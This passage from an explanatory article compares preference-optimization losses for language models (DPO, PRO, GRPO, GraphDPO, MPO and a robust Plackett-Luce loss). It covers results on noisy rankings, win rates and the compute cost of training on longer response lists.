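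GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method, scored lower than the older losses DPO and PRO on GSM8K, higher on MATH-500 and about the same on APPS. GraphDPO beat GRPO on all three. Gupta and colleagues also report a GRPO result far below DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 (10.1% against 16.6% for Mistral 7B), but they trained the model on fixed responses from other models. GRPO normally learns from fresh samples generated by the model being trained, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method works.

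### When the ranking is wrong

Human and reward-model rankings have a related problem. Two responses may differ so slightly that their order is close to chance, and a longer list is likely to contain more such pairs. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, make the Plackett-Luce loss (list MLE again) less trusting of its labels:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{PL}}(\text{given ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} \ell_{\text{PL}}$$

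The second term is the loss under the worst possible ranking, weighted by $\rho$. This ranking is provably the reverse of the model's current order, so a single sort finds it without searching all 40,320 rankings of eight responses.

This extra term also limits how far training separates the responses. With two responses and $\rho = 0.05$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a 95% chance of winning, a score lead of 2.9. If the lead grows beyond that, the loss pushes the scores back together, whereas DPO and PRO keep widening the gap.

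Wu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the rankings in UltraFeedback, keeping the four responses to each prompt the same. One kind of error swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and the other moved a worse response to the top. They then measured how well the trained model ranked new responses, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

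| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Closest pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The Plackett-Luce model kept most of its ranking ability even when the two most closely matched responses in every list were swapped. Putting a wrong response at the top did far more damage, which is consistent with the loss, because its first contrast compares the top response with all the others.

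The correction helped only slightly except in the most extreme case, and it slightly worsened results on clean data. It also needs careful tuning, since at $\rho = 0.10$ the robust loss did worse than the plain one in nine of ten conditions across the 8B model and a 0.6B one. The list loss's advantage over DPO was less consistent on the smaller model, where DPO did better on clean data (0.298 against 0.288). DPO trained on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so its comparison with the list loss again involves a difference in training data as well as in the formula. All these figures measure how well a model ranks existing text, which has been a poor guide to how well it writes.

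A second experiment tested the models' writing. During training, Qwen3-8B generated new responses and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. The table gives the trained model's win rates.

| | Two responses per prompt | Four responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Correction, $\rho = 0.05$ | 27.7% | 28.9% |

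Without the correction, four responses did no better than two. Wu and colleagues conclude that noise in the longer rankings cancels the value of the extra information and that the correction restores it. But the correction produced most of the total gain with only two responses. The pattern was similar for the 0.6B model at $\rho = 0.02$, where the correction raised the win rate from 7.8% to 10.2% with two responses and from 5.9% to 10.5% with four.

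### What longer lists cost

Training on $k$ responses takes $k$ passes through the model, and calculating the loss adds little computation. GraphDPO has a version of its loss whose computation grows linearly with $k$, but its experiments used a slower one because the difference was negligible compared with the passes through the model.

Ranking the responses can take more computation. LiPO's labels require comparing every pair, so doubling a list from eight responses to sixteen raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 120. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this quadratic growth and suggest estimating the labels from a subset of the comparisons. SLiC-HF's knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons but doesn't produce a full ranking. A reward model that scores each response separately needs only one call per response. Unit tests and answer checkers take even less computation but produce many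 ties.

Extra responses can nonetheless be a better use of computation than extra prompts. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, MPO trained on 25% of the data with four responses per prompt did better on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO trained on 50% with two responses per prompt. Both runs processed about the same number of responses. MPO also did better when both methods trained for the same amount of time.

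On easier tasks, the gains from adding more responses per prompt shrink quickly. GraphDPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% with two responses per prompt to 92.0% with four, but only another 0.4 points with eight.
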